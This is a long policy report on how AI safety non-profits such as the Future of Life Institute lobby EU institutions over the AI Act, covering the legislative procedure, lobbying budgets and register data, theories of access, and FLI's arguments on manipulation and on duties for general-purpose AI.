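# How AI safety groups lobby in Brussels: access, framing and appeals to European strategic autonomy

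## How an EU technology law is made and who tries to shape it

AI safety groups are non-profits concerned mainly with severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Since 2021 a few of them, such as the Future of Life Institute and later PauseAI, have lobbied the European Union over its technology laws, especially the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. EU policymakers listened to them partly because of their technical and legal expertise. The groups also argued that rules for large AI models would protect European firms from dependence on American and Chinese developers. Some centre-right lawmakers liked that argument, and opponents of regulation used it too.

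Judging what the lobbying achieved requires knowing at which stages of EU law-making outsiders can still change the outcome. Access, meaning direct contact with decision-makers, helps a lot at some stages and very little at others, and it is not the same as influence over what they decide.

### Who holds the pen

The EU makes most of its laws through the ordinary legislative procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes a proposal. The proposal then goes to the European Parliament, which has 720 directly elected members (MEPs), and the Council, where ministers represent the 27 national governments. Both must agree on an identical text. The procedure allows three readings, but the third has fallen out of use. According to *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service, Parliament and the Council adopted 86% of proposals at first reading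 in the 2019–2024 term and the rest at an early second reading.

Commission officials write the first draft, so they decide what the law covers and what kind of law it is, and these choices are the hardest to undo later. Groups that get involved after the proposal is published can only argue for amendments. Officials drafted the AI Act as a product-safety law for the single market, in the tradition of EU rules on machinery and toys. Civil-society groups and some academics wanted fundamental rights at the centre, and in 2023 Parliament tried to move the text that way. The result was a hybrid, still mostly about product safety and standards, as *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes.

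In Parliament the proposal goes to a lead committee. One political group is given the file and appoints the rapporteur, the MEP who drafts Parliament's position and then leads its negotiating team. Every other group can name a shadow rapporteur, who coordinates that group's amendments and represents it in the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's guide to the procedure. Two committees jointly led work on the AI Act, with Brando Benifei, a Socialist, and Dragoș Tudorache, a liberal, as rapporteurs. The European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group and the largest in Parliament, was represented by shadow rapporteurs, so a lobbyist who wanted the EPP's support had to start with them.

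Other committees with a stake in the subject can write an opinion, which is a set of suggested amendments, and appoint their own rapporteur for it. The lead committee can ignore the suggestions, but the opinion still gives lobbyists another way to get amendments proposed, and an amendment from a committee is harder to overlook than a position paper. Since July 2024 these committees can also ask the full Parliament to vote on whether talks with the Council may begin.

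Few MEPs write their amendments alone. Their advisers read drafts, meet lobbyists and write much of the text, and a lobbyist with a usable paragraph may well get further with an adviser than with the member. Kai Zenner, head of office and digital policy adviser to the German EPP member Axel Voss, is a well-known example. Gstrein and colleagues rely on Zenner's account to explain what Parliament wanted in 2023 from its rules on general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks and which companies use to build other products.

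Outside groups can probably get their wording into a law most easily at the committee stage. Committee members table amendments, the rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs merge them into compromises, and the committee's vote usually fixes Parliament's negotiating mandate. By Del Monte's figures, MEPs challenged 20 of the 187 committee mandates from the 2019–2024 term before the full Parliament and overturned none.

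National governments meanwhile work on their own version in the Council. Their officials negotiate in working parties, and the country holding the Presidency, which rotates every six months, drafts compromise texts until enough governments can accept one. A lobbyist here needs contacts in national capitals and needs to know which government is asking for what, which the Council has made hard to find out. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies, opened an inquiry in 2017 and found, as Del Monte recounts, that the Council did not systematically record which governments took which positions in its preparatory bodies. The Council also marked papers on ongoing talks as internal by default. A company with lobbyists in Paris and Berlin can work around this more easily than a non-profit with a few staff in Brussels.

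Parliament, Council and Commission then meet in trilogue, a closed negotiation on the final text. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues, yet the institutions held 973 of them between 2019 and 2024. Negotiators work from a document with four columns, one for each institution's position and a fourth for the compromise. Politicians settle the contested points, staff handle technical ones in separate meetings, and Parliament and Council also hold bilateral talks. In practice, whoever is drafting the fourth column that week shapes the wording, and this will often be staff. The Commission is supposed to mediate, although one expert Del Monte cites sees it as a committed negotiator for its own draft.

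Lobbyists can still influence points on which the columns differ. They have much less chance of adding an idea that is in none of them, and outsiders may not know what the fourth column contains. In a 2023 case about another technology law, the Digital Markets Act, the Ombudsman stressed that citizens need such documents in time to influence the outcome. Once the negotiators have a deal, lobbyists can change very little. Parliament may amend the deal in principle, but any amendment reopens the talks with the Council, and the EU's court has observed that legislators mostly adopt these deals without substantial changes.

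Drafting continues after the law is published in the Official Journal. Commission officials write guidelines on how they interpret it. For general-purpose AI models, outside experts drafted a Code of Practice that sets out how providers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Technical standards come from European standards bodies, which are private organisations where company engineers do much of the committee work. A firm that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law.

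The Act's wording is often broad enough that these documents decide what a company has to do in practice, yet they draw far less attention than a vote in Parliament. This favours those with the resources to attend the meetings. *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) cites an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The analysis accused a handful of technology giants of dictating, behind closed doors, the guidelines on how their AI systems should respect fundamental rights. Although the accusation comes from a campaigning group, the opportunity for influence it describes is real. The Commission can also propose changes to the law itself, as it did in November 2025 with the AI Omnibus, which would delay and amend parts of the AI Act.

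### Why the EPP matters

No group in Parliament has a majority. These were the seats when the current Parliament first met in July 2024, according to the European Parliament; they have shifted a little since.

| Group | Position | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| The Left | left to far left | 46 |
| Greens/EFA | greens and regionalists | 53 |
| S&D | centre-left | 136 |
| Renew Europe | liberal | 77 |
| EPP | centre-right | 188 |
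| ECR | national-conservative | 78 |
| Patriots for Europe | right-wing populist | 84 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | far right | 25 |
| Non-attached | mixed | 33 |

Parliament needs an absolute majority, 361 votes, to amend or reject the Council's text at second reading. At first reading, a majority of the votes cast is enough. The EPP, S&D and Renew together have 401 seats, or 454 with the Greens. The EPP and the three groups to its right have 375. Without the EPP, the groups from the Left to Renew have only 312, too few for an absolute majority.

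The EPP can still lose votes. In January 2026 the far left, the Greens, the far right and a few rebels from the centre voted together to refer the EU's trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur to the European Court of Justice. But it would make little sense for lobbyists to rely on such an alliance.

The centrist majority of EPP, S&D and Renew still holds in about 85% of plenary votes, according to *The EU is looking more and more like an EPP-led minority government* (2026) by CEPS, a Brussels think tank. The EPP has used the other majority, which relies on far-right votes, to tighten migration rules and to delay or cut back environmental ones. Its leader, Manfred Weber, is willing to win votes with far-right support when talks with the centre fail, but denies any structured cooperation, according to Berliner Morgenpost's *CSU-Politiker Weber bleibt Chef der größten Fraktion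 im EU-Parlament*. Sophia Russack of CEPS is more sceptical. Russack told Walther (2026), in *Has Europe's center-right started relying on the far right?*, that the EPP cannot stop the far right from voting its way but can write amendments that the far right will support.

The arrangement was under strain in late 2026. On 25 November Parliament voted 367 to 268 to speed up environmental impact assessments. Votemap's *Speeding up environmental impact assessments* attributes the result to the EPP and all three groups to its right. S&D and Renew had been negotiating a coalition deal with the EPP for the second half of the term, but suspended the talks until the deal includes strong new safeguards against such votes, according to ABC Color's *Socialistas y liberales suspenden negociación con PPE tras nuevo pacto* (2026).

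In the Parliament of 2019 to 2024, which passed the AI Act by 523 votes to 46, the groups to the EPP's right were too small to give it a majority. Since the 2024 election, the EPP has been able to form a majority with them. A safety rule that the EPP dislikes is therefore more exposed in 2026 than it was in 2023, even if nobody else in Parliament has changed their mind.

### The AI Act in dates

Gstrein and colleagues give most of the dates up to August 2025, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives the date the Act entered into force. The Omnibus dates come from Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* and from *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

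| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 6 December 2022 | Council agrees its position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position |
| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal in trilogue |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the deal |
| 21 May 2024 | Council approves it |
| 12 July 2024 | Official Journal publishes the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
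| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices start to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose AI start to apply |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the AI Omnibus |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and Council agree on the Omnibus |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose AI |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans from the Omnibus start to apply |

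### Who lobbies

AI safety groups are newcomers among many lobbies, and they are small compared with the industry they want to regulate. They focus on the most capable models and the serious harm these could cause, whoever uses them, so they care about how the law defines its terms. For the 2023 trilogue, the Future of Life Institute recommended that the term "general-purpose AI system" include foundation models, the large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A law that covered only finished applications would have placed few obligations on the developers of those models.

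Digital-rights groups approach technology law through fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination. The best-known is the network European Digital Rights, which was among the critics of the Commission's product-safety approach. It typically worries about systems already in use, such as police cameras that recognise faces. Digital-rights groups and AI safety groups can want the same clause for different reasons, and they can also compete for a rapporteur's limited time.

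Consumer groups, led by the European federation BEUC, care about unsafe products, unfair treatment and whether people who are harmed can get compensation. Their concerns fit easily into a product-safety law, which already uses mostly the same vocabulary.

Industry associations represent companies with different interests, so anyone who claims to speak for "European business" on AI is choosing among them. Developers of general-purpose AI models have reason to push legal duties onto the downstream companies that build products on those models, and the downstream companies have reason to push them back. European suppliers of digital infrastructure may want protection from American competitors, while their customers want the cheapest cloud service. In March 2025 nearly a hundred industry leaders, from small digital firms to Airbus, backed a call by the European DIGITAL SME Alliance for an industrial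 strategy to reduce reliance on foreign technology.

### Strategic autonomy and digital sovereignty

Strategic autonomy is the EU's ability to act in important fields without depending on other powers. The phrase comes from defence policy, where the Council said in 2016 that the EU should be able to act alone when necessary and with partners wherever possible. It has since spread to trade, energy and technology. Digital sovereignty is strategic autonomy applied to digital technology, but people who use the term disagree about what it requires.

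On one reading, sovereignty means control through law. Europe did not build most of the technology it uses, but it can set the conditions for selling it in its large single market. Foreign companies that sell there have to comply, and other countries may copy the rules. Scholars call this the "Brussels effect". Csernatoni describes the EU's regulation as a geopolitical strategy to set international benchmarks for AI.

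The other reading is that sovereignty comes from industrial capacity, which means Europe having its own chips, data centres and models. Csernatoni describes how far Europe is from having them. A 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, found that 73% of foundation models since 2017 had come from the United States and 15% from China. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold nearly 70% of Europe's cloud market, and the largest European provider holds about 2%. The EuroStack initiative aims to build European capacity at every level, from semiconductors to computing and connectivity. A report by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, estimated that full independence would cost €300 billion over ten years.

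Nobody seriously disputes the dependence, but there is disagreement about its cause. Critics of the EU's approach say that rules deterred investors and slowed the adoption of AI, so that the attempt to secure sovereignty through law undermined the EU's industrial sovereignty. Csernatoni puts more weight on fragmented markets, scarce venture capital and reliance on foreign cloud providers, and wants to combine strict rules with heavy investment. Market shares alone cannot show which explanation is right, because both would predict similar figures.

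Politicians rarely have to choose between regulation and deregulation. In its position paper on digital policy, the EPP Group (2025) wants the EU to use its regulatory power to shape global digital governance, and wants at least twice as many staff to enforce digital laws. It also wants a "sovereign European digital infrastructure". But the same paper names overregulation as one of the main things holding European companies back, and asks for two euros of savings for every euro of cost that a new law imposes. An AI safety group and a lobbyist for deregulation could both find support for their positions in it.

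The EU's ability to control AI through law may depend on its capacity to build AI. In an October 2026 AFP report carried by The New Indian Express, an anonymous EU official admitted that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American AI companies because Europe relies on US technology. The official said one way for Europe to gain more influence over AI safety was to build its own AI.

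## How small teams get a hearing: staff, money, expertise and contacts

The groups that want the EU to use its legal powers over AI developers have few people in Brussels to make their case. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened its office there in mid-2021, as debate on the proposed AI Act was starting. Its Brussels team had three members when POLITICO profiled the office on 29 November 2022, in an article that the news site NEWS.am retold. One was Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat who had joined in May 2021 and directed FLI's European policy.

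### Staff and money

The digital industry has 733 groups in the Transparency Register, the EU's public database of lobbying organisations. They spend a combined €151 million a year on lobbying, according to figures from the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reported by TechCentral.ie (2025). The total was €113 million in 2023. Meta alone spends €10 million, and Microsoft and Apple €7 million each, according to Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports 890 full-time tech lobbyists, of whom 437 have badges that let them into the European Parliament.

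The AI safety groups are harder to measure. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024) reproduces the EU register entry, as of September 2024, for The Future Society, a Boston-based non-profit that works on AI governance. Other groups have entries in the German parliament's lobby register, which also covers donors. The figures below for FLI come from Deutscher Bundestag's *Future of Life Institute* (2026) and those for PauseAI's German branch from Deutscher Bundestag's *PauseAI Germany* (2026). Those for ControlAI, which campaigns for safety standards and oversight of advanced AI, come from its November entry in Deutscher Bundestag (2026).

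| Group | Lobbyists | Money | Largest named donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | 3 named for Germany | about €38.5 million in donations, 2025 | Lightcone Foundation, nearly all of it |
| The Future Society | 4 people, equal to 2 full-time posts | budget of €1,990,992, 2023 | DALHAP Investments, €750,000 |
| ControlAI | 1 named for Germany | €110,001 to €120,000 in donations, February to December 2025 | Secure Future Research, nearly all of it |
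| PauseAI Germany | 7 named | no donations or membership fees, 2025 | none |

PauseAI's international body is a Dutch foundation that dates from February 2024, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*. Its German branch had 101 members in January 2026 and lists contact with MEPs among its activities. The Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Future Generations and SaferAI also work on severe AI risks and EU policy.

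FLI received more in donations in 2025 than Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent that year to influence EU technology rules, a total that SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* puts at about €35 million. But FLI's income pays for grants, public education and political work in several parts of the world, so only some of it can have gone to Brussels. FLI declares no staff time and no spending on lobbying in Germany, but this is not evidence about its EU work.

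FLI also funds other groups. In 2023 it gave The Future Society €365,000, about 18% of that organisation's budget. Lawmakers who heard similar advice from both were hearing from separate teams with a financial link.

### What the register leaves out

The Future Society's €2 million is its total budget, while the industry's €151 million is an estimate of lobbying spending, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Under the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines*, companies and trade associations estimate what they spend on lobbying, but organisations that do not represent commercial interests must declare their total budget and main types of funding instead. They must also name any funder whose contribution exceeds both €10,000 and 10% of their budget. Since September 2021 they have not had to declare lobbying costs. The Future Society's total includes research and an annual conference,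 the Athens Roundtable, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it went on EU lobbying.

Staff numbers are a better basis for comparison, because companies and non-profits both have to estimate how much working time they spend on lobbying. The Future Society's four people spent between 25% and 75% of their time on it, equivalent to two full-time posts. The industry's total was more than 400 times as large.

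Registration in the EU Transparency Register is voluntary in principle, but an organisation needs it to meet a commissioner or a member of a commissioner's cabinet (private office), get a long-term badge for Parliament or speak at a committee hearing. Other contacts may leave no public record. While the AI Act was under negotiation, the Commission routinely published only the meetings of commissioners, their cabinets and directors-general, although more junior officials do most of the drafting.

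An expert who gives facts or advice in response to a specific request from an EU institution does not count as a lobbyist for doing so. This exemption matters a great deal to groups whose main asset is expertise. If a Commission official calls a researcher at an AI safety group to ask how a clause would work, the call may be more useful to the group than ten formal meetings, and it need not appear in any public record.

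The industry figures are also unreliable. Registrants supply nearly all the data themselves and the sanctions are weak, as Dataharvest's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025) points out. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) found 189 corporate entries that declared at least €1 million. LobbyControl considers at least 16 of them implausibly high and suspects some large lobbies of declaring too little. The €151 million is therefore a rough figure, but even a large error in it would leave the AI safety groups far behind.

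### Why officials open the door

The political scientist Pieter Bouwen offered an explanation in 2002 of why money and headcount do not settle who gets a meeting. Bouwen described access as a trade. EU institutions lack information that they need to make laws, and they give access to those who can supply it. Bouwen called this information "access goods" and distinguished three kinds:

- **Expert knowledge** is the technical understanding needed to write rules for a market or a technology.
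- **Information about the European encompassing interest** concerns what a whole sector needs across the EU.
- **Information about the domestic encompassing interest** concerns what a sector needs in one country.

The institutions want these goods to different degrees. The Commission has to draft detailed laws with a small staff, so it most needs expert knowledge. Parliament judges those drafts from a European point of view, so it most needs to know what would suit Europe as a whole. Governments in the Council want to know how a law would affect their own economies. Bouwen therefore expected large companies to do best with the Commission, European associations with Parliament, and national associations and national champions with the Council.

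Small teams can also take positions faster than associations. A team of three can agree on an amendment in one short meeting, but an association has to consult its members first, and this takes longer the more layers it has.

On this account, the one good AI safety groups can offer is their knowledge of how advanced AI works and how a legal definition might fail to cover it. They do not represent an industry or a country, and 101 members in Germany are too few to count as an encompassing interest. They should therefore find access to the Commission easiest and access to national ministries hardest.

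The Future Society's meetings fit this reasonably well. LobbyFacts lists seven with senior Commission officials up to September 2024, though one seems to be a duplicate. Of the other six, five concerned the AI Act, and four of those were with one cabinet member, Werner Stengg. Three took place in the nine weeks before negotiators reached their deal on 8 December 2023. That is good access at a useful moment for an organisation with two full-time posts for EU work. But LobbyFacts counts only Commission meetings, so it cannot show whether The Future Society did worse with other EU institutions.

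National governments behaved much as Bouwen would have expected. Aleph Alpha, a German AI start-up, met senior members of the German government 12 times between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). The company could present itself as part of Germany's industrial future, which no AI safety group could do.

Bouwen's theory fits Parliament less well. FLI's best-documented contacts were there, even though it did not speak for European industry or any large group of voters. Bouwen wrote about companies and may have underrated how much individual MEPs need technical help. An MEP with a handful of assistants had to take positions on a long and technical law, while the Commission had whole departments to help it. The theory also explains only who gets a meeting, not whose advice lawmakers take.

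### How the teams make themselves useful

Legal and technical skill seems to have mattered most. Kai Zenner, adviser to the centre-right MEP Axel Voss, told POLITICO that FLI's staff were "rather pragmatic" and had "legal and technical expertise". He thought they were sometimes too worried about technology but raised many good points. Lawmakers could evidently find FLI's comments on a draft useful without sharing its fears about humanity's future.

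Large companies can supply the same service in much greater volume. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes a 134-page document that Meta sent to national governments during the trilogue. Meta copied the negotiators' four-column format, but filled the fourth column with "Meta's suggestion" and reasons for rewording dozens of articles. A small team cannot do this for a whole law, so it has to choose a few clauses and know them better than anyone else involved in the negotiations.

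FLI chose subjects on which it had little competition. Brakel had gone into AI policy because he thought he could achieve something there and few others seemed to be working on it. POLITICO described the Brussels team as leading the lobbying on little-known AI issues. One of these was general-purpose AI, which the Commission's proposal had not specifically addressed. An organisation that starts early on a neglected subject can become the one officials call for an explanation, but that advantage does not last. When ChatGPT made general-purpose AI famous at the end of 2022, the largest technology companies sent their chief executives to Brussels.

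Well-known people help a group get a first meeting. FLI's president is Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its German entry lists him as one of the three people who lobby for it directly. In 2022 its outside advisers included the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the actors Morgan Freeman and Alan Alda. A famous scientist can reassure politicians who cannot judge the technical arguments themselves, while actors probably help more with press coverage than with persuading shadow rapporteurs.

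FLI also runs a public website about the AI Act, and a newcomer could easily take it for an official site because its address combines the law's name with the EU's domain ending. Every two weeks FLI publishes *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, written by Risto Uuk, with news and analysis of the law. The newsletter costs little compared with a large lobbying office, and it is useful to people on every side, including company lawyers who disagree with FLI on most issues. Through it, FLI regularly gets its name in front of these readers without asking them for anything. Producing it also means that a small team has to keep up with each stage of the law. There is no sign that the newsletter itself changed a clause, nor would one be expected.

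The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has a separate monthly newsletter for its supporters, which had more than 41,000 subscribers in November 2023. That month's issue, *Save the EU AI Act*, campaigned openly against corporate attempts to weaken the law. Keeping the two publications separate makes sense, since a reference work loses readers if it starts campaigning.

Some groups also pay others to lobby for them. FLI states in its German entry that it works partly through third parties, while ControlAI and PauseAI Germany state that they do all their lobbying themselves. EU rules require a consultancy to name every client it lobbies for, so a non-profit's hired lobbyists can be traced through the consultancies' entries as well as its own. Consultants mostly offer contacts and knowledge of procedure, which a new office lacks and its technical experts are unlikely to have.

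### One word in the ban on manipulative AI

FLI's work on manipulation shows what a small team can attempt. Article 5 of the AI Act bans a short list of practices. In the Commission's proposal of April 2021, one of them was the use of "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. The Commission's example was an inaudible sound played in truck drivers' cabins to make them drive for longer than is safe.

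FLI objected to the word "subliminal", and Brakel argued that limiting the rule to subliminal techniques would create loopholes. A subliminal technique works below the level of perception, as the sound in the truck does. Most of the manipulation that people worry about happens in the open. For example, a chatbot might learn that a lonely user spends more money after a certain kind of flattery. The user reads every word, so the technique is not subliminal, although the user may have no idea why the messages work so well.

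By November 2022 Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, was pushing for a broader ban, according to POLITICO. The Council's text of December 2022 still banned only subliminal techniques. Parliament's position of June 2023 added "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and this phrase remained after the trilogue.

| Element | Proposal of 2021 | Final law of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
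| Technique | subliminal | subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Aim or result | used in order to distort behaviour materially | has the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour materially |
| Test for the distortion | none | appreciably impairs the ability to make an informed decision |
| Target | a person | a person or a group |
| Harm | physical or psychological, caused or likely | significant, caused or reasonably likely |

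The final ban largely meets FLI's specific complaint, but it is still narrow. It clearly covers more techniques than the proposal did, and it also covers financial harm, which the proposal left out. The chatbot in the example could now fall under the ban, but only if someone shows that it impaired a person's judgement, that the person would otherwise have decided differently, and that significant harm followed or was reasonably likely. The word "purposefully" may also give a company room to argue that its system became manipulative by accident.

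FLI's influence on this change is much less clear. The order of events is consistent with FLI having had an effect, since FLI objected, then the rapporteur took up the point, Parliament changed the text and the change became law. But consumer and digital-rights groups also wanted stronger protection against manipulation, and Tudorache may well have reached the same view without any of them. The request suited a small team because it concerned one phrase, a lawyer could explain the problem in a minute, and it came early enough for the rapporteur to act on it in Parliament's own text.

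### Counting meetings

Most meetings on the AI Act were with companies. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Industry and trade associations had 84 of them, civil society groups had 12, and academics or research institutes had one. Google alone had ten, almost as many as all civil society groups combined.

Parliament was somewhat more open. MEPs reported 277 meetings on AI between January and 12 October 2023. Of these, 185 were with industry and trade associations, or two-thirds, up from 56% in 2019 to 2022. Civil society's share fell from 13% to about 10%. The busiest month was March 2023, with 67 meetings, just as the rapporteurs were proposing to classify systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. These figures are incomplete because, until November 2023, Parliament required only MEPs with a formal role on a file to publish their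 meetings.

Two figures are in circulation for the share of Commission meetings held with corporate interests in 2023. *Byte by byte*, published that November, counted 84 out of 97, which is the source of the often-quoted 86% (it is closer to 87%). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* repeated the figure in December, before the year was over. In March 2024 the same organisation put the 2023 share at 78%, without giving the underlying numbers.

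The most likely explanation is that 86% covers the year up to the autumn and 78% covers all of it. If industry had no more meetings after the first 84, 11 more meetings with others would have brought its share down to 78%. If companies had half of the later meetings, the same drop would have taken about 30 in total, which is plausible for the hectic last weeks of the negotiations, when The Future Society alone had two meetings in November. But Corporate Europe Observatory may also have changed its categories, since "corporate interests" need not mean the same as "industry and trade associations". Another of its articles, from March 2024, says that 78% of senior officials met industry, which is a different quantity and probably a slip. The 86% is the safer figure to use, with its cut-off date, because anyone can see what went into it.

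The imbalance shown by both figures seems to have grown since. According to an analysis by the news outlet Table.Media, cited by LobbyControl, non-governmental organisations had 22% of meetings with commissioners' cabinets under Ursula von der Leyen's first Commission (2019 to 2024) and have 16% under her second. When the Commission held five workshops to prepare its 2025 proposals for simplifying digital law, the 138 participants included 114 companies and nine civil-society organisations.

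None of these counts separates AI safety groups from the rest of civil society. *Who really has the EU's ear?* (Kergueno, 2026) reports that MEPs often log meetings under names that do not match the register, so Parliament's data cannot be used to separate them either.

Meeting counts also don't show how much information regular contact provides. On 17 October 2023 the press reported that the trilogue negotiators were considering a separate tier of rules for the most capable models. Microsoft had already sent governments an updated position paper, dated 13 October, that argued for rules covering only such models. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the company had inside knowledge of the talks. This is very likely, although the source could have been a leak that others received too. A four-day delay matters in a trilogue, because governments may have made up their minds by the time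 a group reads about a compromise in the newspaper.

### Musk, effective altruism and American money

FLI's backers were an obvious weak point. In 2022 they included Elon Musk; Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype; and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Musk had just bought Twitter and dismissed much of its staff, and regulators were watching. POLITICO suggested that the connection could make lawmakers nervous about talking to FLI. Musk later founded the AI developer xAI, which gave critics another reason to ask whose interests the donations served.

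FLI's record in Brussels is fairly good evidence against the suspicion that it was working for Silicon Valley. POLITICO reported that Google and Microsoft had been on the losing side of FLI's arguments, and FLI spent the autumn of 2023 campaigning against the industry's lobbying. Musk's money has also become less relevant. Of the €38.5 million FLI received in donations in 2025, at most about €40,000 came from donors other than the Lightcone Foundation, so Musk cannot have given much directly that year.

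That leaves FLI dependent on a single donor. FLI describes the gift as unrestricted, meaning the foundation did not tie it to a particular purpose, and ControlAI says the same of its own main donation. The Future Society says in its EU entry that it represents only its own interests. These declarations deserve some weight, since donors who wanted to direct a group's work would normally attach conditions. Still, an organisation that gets nearly all its income from one donor has good reason to keep that donor happy, even without conditions.

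The links to effective altruism caused a different kind of trouble. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its followers prioritize preventing human extinction. FLI received $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement, according to EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*. POLITICO's article appeared less than three weeks after the collapse of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Bankman-Fried was then the movement's most famous donor, so the connection was especially awkward to explain in Brussels.

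Critics mostly worried that a group with these beliefs would draw attention to unlikely disasters and away from present harm. Brakel replied that failures of AI safety were already happening, citing plane crashes in which pilots could not overrule an autopilot and the storming of the US Capitol, which Brakel blamed on algorithms trained to keep people engaged. Brakel said the harm might get worse as these systems became more powerful. This was a shrewd answer for Brussels, where a product safety law was under discussion and officials were used to thinking about faulty machines. But the examples are open to dispute, because many things caused the attack on the Capitol, and an autopilot that pilots cannot overrule is a design fault that older safety rules already address.

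Foreign funding could be the most awkward of these problems for groups that warn Europe about depending on American technology. FLI is based in California. ControlAI gives the Bundestag an address in Washington, and The Future Society's EU entry lists the same Boston address for both its head office and its EU office. An opponent could reasonably ask why Americans should advise Europe on its independence. Companies such as Meta, Microsoft and Apple were badly placed to raise that objection, as American companies themselves. European start-ups and their governments could raise it more easily, and they had their own ideas about what independence required.

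## The argument that regulating large AI models protects European firms

In May 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) argued that strict duties for the developers of general-purpose AI would reduce the burden on European firms that build products on those developers' systems. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) makes this case in six pages and adds four draft articles, worded so that a lawmaker could copy them into the Act. FLI was trying to undo a change that the Council had proposed six months earlier.

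### How the Council exempted the developers

The Commission's proposal tied most duties to a system's intended purpose, the use its provider specifies. For instance, software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, unlike software that recommends films, so its provider has to meet a list of requirements before selling it. A large language model can help with both tasks, and the proposal had no category for it.

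Slovenia, which held the Council Presidency in late 2021, proposed a new Article 52a in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021). Under this article, selling a general-purpose AI system would not in itself trigger any of the AI Act's requirements. Duties would begin when a company put the system to a use that the Act covered, or built it into a product for such a use. That company would then legally be the provider, even if it had not changed the system. The Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021) justifies this on the grounds that a developer may have little or no influence over whether somebody else's product complies.

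This is true, but the customer has just as little influence over how the developer built the model. The Commission's original text would have had much the same effect as Article 52a. In *How the EU can take on the challenge posed by general-purpose AI*, a Mozilla Foundation brief, Gahntz and Pershan (2022) point out that anyone who adapted a general-purpose system to a specific purpose would have taken over all the provider's responsibilities. Article 52a made this explicit, which gave FLI a clear target.

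### The steps of the argument

FLI's case comes down to four claims:

1. A few large companies, almost all of them American or Chinese, develop general-purpose AI.
2. If the Act exempts them, European downstream companies have to do all the work of complying.
3. Many downstream companies cannot do that work, because they do not know enough about the system or cannot afford it.
4. Small European firms then lose access to the best AI, and Europe falls behind the United States and China.

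FLI concluded that the developers should share responsibility for safety with the companies that use their systems.

The claim about who develops the models had solid support. FLI listed nine influential systems, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and China's Wu Dao 2.0, none of which was made by an EU company. The German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung also says that a few companies, mostly large technology firms and businesses they have invested in, develop nearly all such models.

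The claim about compliance work holds mainly for high-risk uses. A firm that used a language model to write advertisements would have had few duties with or without Article 52a. FLI wrote that hundreds of companies might build on a single system, but did not estimate how many would work in recruitment, medicine or other high-risk fields, so it is hard to tell how large the burden would have been.

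FLI had a stronger argument about the information that downstream companies lack. Gahntz and Pershan give the example of an employer, company A, that wants to summarise job applicants' writing samples with a language model from company B. Company A uses the model over the internet and never sees the data it was trained on. It therefore cannot show that the data met the Act's standards or document how the model works, and company B may regard both the data and the model's workings as trade secrets. Hiring lawyers would not give company A the data.

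The claim that Europe would therefore fall behind is much weaker. The Act applies to everyone who sells in the EU, so an American start-up selling recruitment software in Germany would have had the same duties as a German one. European firms would have been at a disadvantage mainly because they make more of their sales in the EU. Developers that wanted hospitals and banks as customers would also have had a commercial reason to provide the necessary documents, though a small firm could hardly have forced them to.

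Small firms may struggle more with overlaps between the AI Act and other EU laws, such as those on medical devices and machinery, than with the Act itself, as interviews with companies for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) suggest. But the Act's high-risk rules had not yet started to apply, so the companies were partly describing a burden they expected.

### ALLAI, small firms and Mozilla

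FLI credited much of the argument to ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, founded by three Dutch members of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI. ALLAI mostly approaches the subject through fundamental rights, as its series of papers on the proposal, *AIA in-depth*, shows. In the paper from that series that FLI cited, ALLAI objected to several exemptions because they weakened the Act's protection of health, safety and fundamental rights.

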